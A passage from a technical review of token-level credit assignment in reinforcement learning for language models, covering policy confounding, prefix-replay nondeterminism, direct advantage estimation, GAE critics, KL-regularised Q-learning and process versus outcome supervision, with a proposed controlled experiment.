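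For token advantages, these results concern the outcome that a token affects. If r is a reward model's score, an exact advantage is a token's causal effect on that score, even if the reward model learned from confounded choices. This effect may differ from the token's effect on what people would prefer.

### Correlations that the policy creates

A policy can also create misleading correlations. Suau illustrates this with an agent in a corridor, which must collect a key at one end before opening a door at the other. During training, the agent starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches the door. Its network can then rely on position alone, and the agent fails if it starts next to the door without the key. Suau calls this policy confounding. Position predicts the reward under the policy, but placing the agent at that position would not produce the reward.

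A text prefix contains all of the language model's input, so policy confounding does not change the exact advantage, but it can affect a network that estimates values. If a model nearly always writes correct working before "therefore", the network may learn to assign a high value to any text that reaches "therefore". It would then overvalue text with faulty working and give too little credit to a token that starts to correct the fault.

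Suau argues that training on advantages instead of action-values reduces policy confounding. In the corridor, opening the door with the key has an action-value of 1 under every policy he examines, but its advantage is 0.305 when the agent chooses the best action half the time and 0.006 when it does so 90% of the time. The advantage of trying the door without the key falls from −0.695 to −0.994. Each advantage is the value of the agent's full situation minus the average over all situations at the same position, so common successes have advantages near zero and rare failures have large negative ones.

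In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages also did well when forced off their usual paths, while those trained on action-values did poorly. The benefit disappeared in the corridor environment when Suau rescaled the advantages within each batch, as most implementations of PPO do. He does not claim that advantages guarantee a causal representation, and he draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

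### Replaying a response with one token changed

Researchers can test a token's effect directly by cutting a response just before the token, then having the model complete it several times with the original token and several times with a replacement. The difference between the two average rewards estimates Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), where a is the original token and a′ is the replacement. This compares the token with a single alternative, whereas its advantage compares it with the average over the policy's choices.

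The usual way to restart the model is to feed it the prefix as a new prompt. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested whether this gives the same result as continuing from the numbers the model stored while writing the original response. The results can differ because rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. That order changes with the other requests in the batch and with whether the model reads the prefix all at once or writes it token by token.

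Matteson used school-level mathematics problems and tokens for which the model's two most probable choices were close. For each token, he compared the chosen token with the best alternative in three passes:

1. Continue from the stored state.
2. Repeat the same requests from the stored state, to measure how much the estimates vary anyway.
3. Clear the stored state and feed the prefix in again.

All three passes used the same random seeds. The table shows how often the sign of the estimated effect (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass, counting only tokens with a non-zero estimate in at least one pass.

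| Model and completions per version | Repeated from stored state | Re-fed prefix | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 without random sampling | 13.8% | 40.2% | 26.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 26.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 27.8 |

Re-feeding therefore added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement, or 7 to 21 points among tokens with a non-zero estimate in the first pass. Most of the changes were to or from zero. The estimate switched between positive and negative for 0.5% to 6.2% of tokens with re-feeding, compared with 0% to 5.9% for the repeat.

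Not all of these disagreements are errors in the estimated effect. A tiny change in the probabilities can make the sampler pick a different token, and the rest of the completion may then differ too, so re-feeding partly amounts to drawing a new sample from almost the same policy. In the main test, re-feeding changed the average estimate by −0.011, which Matteson could not distinguish from zero. Because of rounding, the next token depends slightly on more than the prefix, but this adds noise rather than confounding as long as the other requests in the batch are unrelated to the reward.

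The noise matters more when researchers use the estimates to pick important tokens. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main test, 68% of the tokens selected in either the first pass or the re-fed pass were selected in both, compared with 84% for the first pass and its repeat. With 16 completions per version, the figures were 90% and 96%.

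Matteson also ran the test with arithmetic routines whose rounding does not depend on the batch, and all three passes gave identical estimates for all 395 tokens. He recommends these routines over resuming from stored states, although he develops a tool for saving them. The tests cover one set of problems and one inference program, and he did not compare two re-fed passes with each other.

Identical estimates can still be inaccurate. If both versions of a response have a 50% chance of success, the token has no effect, but an effect estimated from four independent completions of each version will be at least 0.5 in either direction about 29% of the time. With sixteen completions of each, this falls to about 0.7%.

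## Estimating token advantages from comparisons and using them in training

Restarting a model from a prefix can measure one token's effect, but a response has hundreds of tokens and most of their effects are small. If a model answers correctly half the time, its reward has a variance of 0.25. In a 500-token response, the token advantages together account for this variance, so a typical advantage is about √(0.25/500), or 0.02. The difference between two averages of 1,000 completions each has a random error of about the same size when the chance of success is near one half. To estimate every token's advantage, a developer has to pool information across responses.

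### Direct advantage estimation

Direct advantage estimation (DAE), which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits advantages to the rewards of finished responses without first learning the value of every prefix. For a language model, it works as follows:

1. At each prefix s of a response, a network outputs a number f(s, a) for every token a in the vocabulary. It also outputs an estimate V̂(x) for the prompt.
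2. Subtracting the average under the target policy centres these numbers: Â(s, a) = f(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) f(s, a′).
3. The estimated reward is V̂(x) plus the Â of each token in the response.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the actual reward.

The target policy already computes all the probabilities in step 2, so centring adds little computation. Producing the outputs f takes more resources. If the network has 4,096 internal values at each position and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, a separate output layer for f needs about 524 million weights.

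The two-token example has four unknowns: V(x) and the advantages of *a*, of *c* after *a*, and of *c* after *b*. Centring gives the other advantages. Each of the four responses supplies one equation, and solving them gives V(x) = 0.44 and advantages of +0.16, +0.40 and +0.60, in that order, as before.

Using the known probabilities also removes some sampling error. Suppose the model writes *ac* three times and *ad* once. The average reward after *a* is then 0.8, although V(a) is 0.6. If the data also contain *bc* and *bd*, the regression still gives V(a) = 0.6, because centring uses the model's probabilities for *c* and *d* instead of their frequencies in the sample.

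Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, explain this benefit in terms of control variates. A control variate is a quantity with a known average that one subtracts from a noisy measurement to reduce the noise. If a developer knew the exact token advantages, subtracting them from the reward of a single response would give V(x) exactly. But the developer has to estimate the advantages from the same responses, which adds an error that shrinks as 1/n with n samples, faster than the usual 1/√n.

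Pan and colleagues also run the regression from every later point in a trajectory. For each prefix sₜ of a text response, this means fitting V̂(sₜ) plus the advantages of the remaining tokens to the reward for the whole response. A 500-token response then gives 500 equations, though they all contain the same reward.

They show that one can't instead learn an action's advantage from the advantages of the actions that follow it. In the two-token example, the second token's advantages average zero after both *a* and *b*, so they don't show which first token is better. An estimator has to use either the final reward or a value for the next prefix.

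### Coverage when most prefixes occur once

DAE can also learn from responses that another policy generated. In plain text generation, the correct values and advantages reproduce every response's reward exactly, so their squared error is zero however often each response appears. Pan and Schölkopf used this property in 2024 to extend DAE to data from any behaviour policy with enough coverage. The method doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which developers often lack for human writing and old datasets.

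But suppose *bd* never appears in the data. That leaves three equations for the four unknowns. The true solution still fits, but so does one in which V(x) is 0.6, both first tokens have an advantage of zero, and *c* has an advantage of +0.20 after *b*. The reward for *bd* is 0 under the true solution and 0.53 under the other. Without that one response, the data don't determine the first token's credit, even though they contain both *a* and *b*.

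*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* states the coverage condition for complete histories, which in text are prefixes, so every prefix the target policy can produce must have some chance of appearing in the data. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so any model that samples without discarding unlikely tokens meets this condition. But the condition concerns what could appear in unlimited data, and a real dataset contains almost none of the possible prefixes.

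If a prompt has two recorded responses of 100 tokens each that differ from the first token onwards, the regression has to determine 200 advantages from two rewards. It could fit both rewards perfectly by putting all the credit on the last tokens, or on any others.

Centring does little to prevent this, because tokens that don't appear in the responses can balance the average. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and the regression gives it an advantage of +0.5, the alternatives must average −4.5. That is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the squared error alone doesn't penalise it. Restricting the estimated values to that range would help.

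Coverage therefore has to come from similarities between prefixes. In the theoretical version of RTO, for example, Zhong and colleagues assume that a token's reward is a linear function of known features. The data then only have to cover the directions in which the features vary, which is far easier than covering every prefix. Neural networks don't have the guarantee that this linear assumption provides. DAE depends on generalisation as much as DPO does, although it estimates a different quantity.

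A developer can check the estimated advantages by having the target policy complete a prefix of a response many times and averaging the rewards. The average should equal V̂(x) plus the sum of the estimated advantages for the tokens in that prefix. A low training error is much weaker evidence, since a large network can memorise the rewards and still divide them wrongly among the tokens.

The method also needs the luck term if chance events occur during a response. In a case based on Pan and Schölkopf's counterexample, a tool fails half the time, which ends the response with a reward of 0. If the tool works, the model gives either a right answer, worth 1, or a wrong one, worth 0. The target policy gives the two answers equally often, so the true value of the prompt is 0.25. If 90% of the recorded answers are right, DAE without the luck term estimates this value as 0.13. The error disappears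 when the data come from the target policy.

### Fitting the regression to comparisons

If a reward model has scored each response, DAE can use the scores directly. For raw comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the two responses share V(x), so it cancels from their score difference. One can then minimise

−log σ(sum of Â in the chosen response − sum of Â in the rejected response)

This is the DPO loss with centred terms in place of log-ratios. TDPO, as first derived, has this form, with terms centred under the reference model. Its accuracy was barely higher than DPO's, so centring alone may not improve predictions much. This result doesn't show whether the individual terms are right.

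A third option is to fit the win probability itself, using the two-player game. This method regresses the annotator's choice, 1 or 0, on the value of the game plus the terms for both responses, which requires a network that can take one response as input while assigning credit in the other. Random disagreement between annotators doesn't bias the regression. If a response wins 90% of its comparisons against another, a prediction of 0.9 minimises the average squared error. The disagreement arises after both responses are complete, so it can't influence later tokens as a tool's output can.

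Pan and colleagues extended DAE to this game in *Estimating Effects of Tokens in Preference Learning* (2024) and applied it to HH-RLHF. They claim in the abstract that the method can estimate how individual tokens affect the overall preference. The abstract does not specify the language model, target policy or loss, and it contains no numbers or examples of token estimates.

The evidence for the claim would be strong if the estimates matched the results of completing the same prefixes many times, using the same target policy as the estimates. Picking out words that a reader finds important would be weaker evidence, because a model could do that and still get the size of the effects wrong. The abstract does not claim that training on the estimates improves a model.

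### Results in games

The detailed results come from experiments in video games and small artificial environments. Pan and colleagues compared DAE with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way of estimating advantages in PPO. GAE combines the errors of a learned value function, called a critic, over several steps.

One of their tests used a 128-state version of the chain, in which an agent chooses "up" or "down" and the true advantages are known. Over 100 runs, DAE's estimates approached the true advantages, while GAE's stayed noisy because they included later rewards that the action didn't affect. GAE still produced better policies early in training, before DAE's network had learned much. The chain suits DAE unusually well because actions in it have no lasting effects, whereas every token in a text changes all the later prefixes.

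They then used both estimators in PPO. In all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, DAE scored higher over 50 runs of 10 million frames. The next table covers 49 full Atari games, with ten runs of 40 million frames for each. It compares scores averaged over all of training. Two methods count as similar if their averages, plus or minus one standard error, overlap.

| Network | DAE better | GAE better | Similar |
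|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | 10 | 7 |
| Wider | 35 | 8 | 6 |
| Deeper | 35 | 6 | 8 |

This is good evidence that DAE can improve training when states recur and rewards arrive often. Pan and colleagues tuned two of DAE's settings on MinAtar before the Atari test, but they started from PPO settings that other researchers had already tuned.

The 2024 experiments used recorded play from earlier policies. Pan and Schölkopf trained each agent for 10 million frames and averaged the results over 20 runs. They changed only how the agent learned from stretches of 8, 16 or 32 recorded steps. The uncorrected method treats the recorded actions as though the target policy had chosen them. The older Tree Backup method weights what follows each recorded action by that action's probability under the target policy, and uses estimated action-values for the alternatives.

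| Game and number of steps | Uncorrected | DAE | DAE with luck term | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 8 | 5,800 | 9,573 | 9,423 | 9,411 |
| Breakout, 32 | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders, 8 | 5,562 | 15,116 | 18,087 | 15,615 |
| Space Invaders, 32 | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |
| Seaquest, 8 | 14 | 414 | 839 | 312 |
| Seaquest, 32 | 4 | 822 | 1,225 | 266 |

Breakout and Space Invaders have deterministic transitions, like plain text, while Seaquest has random ones. Correcting for the recorded actions clearly mattered in all three. But DAE scored lower with 32 steps than with 8 in both deterministic games, while Tree Backup scored higher. This is a concern for text because the reward may arrive hundreds of tokens after a choice.

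Tree Backup can lose most of a reward's weight over such distances, because it multiplies the target policy's probabilities for successive tokens. If each recorded token has a probability of 0.9 under that policy, a reward 100 tokens later keeps only about 0.003% of its weight.

Pan and Schölkopf also found that DAE could diverge when the target policy always chose the action with the highest estimated advantage, so they used a slowly changing average of past policies as the target. A developer who updates a language model while estimating its advantages would face a similar choice of target policy.

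The 2026 agent matched Rainbow with a tenth of the data, training for 20 million frames on each of the 47 Atari games in five separate runs. With its largest network, it also learned from fewer frames than DreamerV3, a method that learns to predict the game. But the agent had recurrent memory and a deeper network than standard Rainbow, so DAE doesn't account for all of the improvement. When Rainbow had the deeper network too, the DAE agent needed its largest network to match it.

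In an ablation, the full agent had an interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of results) of 2.79. Replacing its memory with the last few frames reduced the score to 2.33, removing the luck term reduced it to 1.75, and learning from one step at a time instead of sixteen reduced it to 1.05. The luck term has no role in plain text, but the benefit of looking several steps ahead should apply to text too.

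### Critics, reward models and fresh completions

PPO normally relies on a critic. If V̂ is the critic's estimate, the temporal-difference error at a token is

δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

with the actual reward in place of V̂(sₙ₊₁) at the last token. These errors add up to the reward minus V̂(x) even if the critic is wrong at every prefix between the prompt and the end. GAE gives token t the credit

δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

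where λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the credit is only the change in the critic's estimate. When λ is 1, it is the final reward minus V̂(sₜ), which has the right average apart from a number that depends only on the prefix, but also includes the effects of all the later tokens.

Suppose the critic in the two-token example gives both *a* and *b* a value of 0.44. The first error is then always zero, and the average credit for *a* is λ × 0.16. With λ = 0.95, this is 5% less than the true advantage. If the critic's value stayed the same until the last token, a token 100 positions before the end would receive only about 0.6% of its true advantage.

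Chen and colleagues describe a related failure in which the critic's values are much smaller than the final reward. Most tokens then get roughly the full reward as credit, so their credits have the same sign. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few patterns the reward model scores highly can dominate the updates. Credits are close to the full reward only when λ is close to 1. With a smaller λ, the same critic concentrates the credit near the end of the response.

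Critics have another advantage in many environments because they can combine experience from different routes to the same state. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the eventual variance of temporal-difference learning is no higher than that of averaging complete returns. Their main analysis draws new samples from every state at each update, which for text would mean restarting the model from every prefix. If the data contain only complete responses and each prefix has its own value, temporal-difference learning converges to the average reward of the responses that start with that prefix, just as Monte Carlo estimation does. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so a critic can improve on this average only by treating different prefixes as similar.

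A developer can also apply a reward model to unfinished text, but a model trained on complete responses scores a prefix as if the response ended there. It would give "The capital is" a low score, even if the policy would finish the sentence correctly 70% of the time. The differences between successive scores would still add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, so checking the total would not reveal this error. Centring the differences would require scoring the prefix with every possible next token.

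Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the first halves of responses to predict which full response people preferred. This avoids part of the problem, because the models are trained on unfinished text. But their predictions are based on how the original writer finished each response, and the target policy might finish it very differently.

Monte Carlo completions estimate the right quantity directly. In VinePPO (2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with the average reward of new completions, and reported better results than ordinary PPO on mathematics problems. They started the completions between reasoning steps instead of at every token, which requires much less computation. Ten completions from every prefix of a 500-token response would take about 1.25 million tokens if each completed response were also 500 tokens long. Ten completions from each of ten evenly spaced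 steps would take about 25,000. The estimates then measure how much each step contributed, but don't divide its credit among its tokens.

### KL-regularised Q-learning

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, combine the policy and the critic differently. Their method, KLQ, writes the action-value of a token as

Q(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + V(s)

The policy is an ordinary language model, and a small extra output layer estimates V. KLQ fits Q to returns from responses newly sampled from the current policy, using the same λ weighting as GAE. KLQ has no separate policy-gradient loss because changing Q also changes the policy's probabilities.

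The penalty for leaving the reference model cancels part of the temporal-difference error. Before the last token, and without discounting, the error is

V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) − β log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ))

When this is zero everywhere and the last token's error is also zero, the log-ratios are the soft advantages from DPO. KLQ is designed to reach that solution using rewards for new responses, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. Brown and colleagues argue that one-step estimates are unsuitable for this task because the reward model gives its score only at the end of the response.

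They prove that KLQ makes the same updates as a modified form of PPO if each optimisation is exact. This form of PPO has two penalties, one that keeps the policy near the reference model and one that keeps it near the previous policy. Their experiments use a setting for which the second penalty is zero, so the theorem doesn't show that KLQ and standard PPO are interchangeable.

Brown and colleagues tested KLQ on summarisation and on dialogues from HH-RLHF, starting from fine-tuned versions of Pythia-1B. KLQ did about as well as PPO on the training objective and used the same compute per update, and a language model judge consistently preferred KLQ's responses. Because both methods assign credit token by token, the results are evidence about how to learn action-values but don't show whether token credit works better than whole-response credit.

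### Token credit and whole-response credit in training

Exact token advantages and whole-response credit have the same expected policy gradient, so any improvement must come from lower noise or from how an imperfect algorithm uses the credit. Reported gains from token-level methods often involve other changes as well. *TGDPO* reports improvements over the best baseline of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but its token rewards also change how far the policy may move from the reference model at each token. Zhou and colleagues achieved their gains with T-REG by adding a token-level term to the DPO loss, which also changes the objective.

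The RTO variants are closer to a controlled comparison. Zhong and colleagues got better results by giving the same log-ratios as rewards earlier in the response. This may be because GAE with λ below 1 weakens a distant reward unless the critic has learned to predict it. If so, earlier rewards would help even if some went to the wrong tokens.

Cheng and colleagues found that GRPO already tends to favour tokens with higher advantages, even though it assigns credit to whole responses. Token estimates therefore have to improve on a method that already averages out some of its mistakes across a batch. They are most likely to help when responses are long and the batch is too small for this averaging to work well.

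### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision judges only the finished response, so the learner has to work out which step was at fault. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, but it costs more. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard coverage assumptions, the data needed to learn from outcomes exceeds that needed with process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

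This rules out an exponential disadvantage, but a polynomial factor can still be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, it would be 100 for a ten-step solution and 250,000 for a response treated as 500 tokens. The coverage assumptions also exclude much of what makes text difficult, since a dataset that misses important continuations may not determine the best response.

They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. For plain text, this follows from the telescoping sum. Using a fixed policy's advantages as step rewards gives each response a total of its original reward minus V(x), so the best response is the same whichever policy is used. Using action-values instead would add up the values of all the prefixes, and with positive rewards a policy could increase its total by writing a longer response.

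A developer who has only outcome labels can therefore create process rewards by estimating advantages. These estimates may be inaccurate or require a lot of compute, and they don't necessarily contain information that the outcome labels lacked.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A direct test would train copies of one language model on the same prompts, with the same judge and the same penalty for leaving the reference model. Only the credit would differ:

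- Whole-response credit, using the reward minus the average of the other responses to the prompt.
- Nearly exact token advantages, from a very large number of fresh completions.
- DAE estimates of those advantages.
- The nearly exact advantages in a random order within each response, which keeps their total but gives them to the wrong tokens.

Measuring nearly exact advantages is practical only for short responses, so the test would start with a task that needs perhaps 20 or 30 tokens. The developer should not also use the completions from those measurements as extra training examples. The developer should report results for an equal number of training responses and for an equal amount of computation, because an estimator may reduce the number of responses needed but use more computation than this saves.

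In a 500-token response, whole-response credit is typically about 22 times as large as a single token advantage, although the expected gradients are equal. Many PPO implementations rescale credit to a standard size within each batch. Here, that would make the token updates much larger, so any improvement might come from the larger step rather than from better credit. It would be fairer to turn off the rescaling and tune each method's step size separately with the same budget.

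The experiment should measure the error of DAE's estimates on unseen prefixes, the noise in the gradients, and the quality of the final responses according to a judge not used in training. It should repeat each run several times and compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model. If the nearly exact advantages don't improve on whole-response credit, a better estimator won't help on that task. If they do improve on it but DAE's estimates don't, the remaining problem is estimating the advantages accurately enough.
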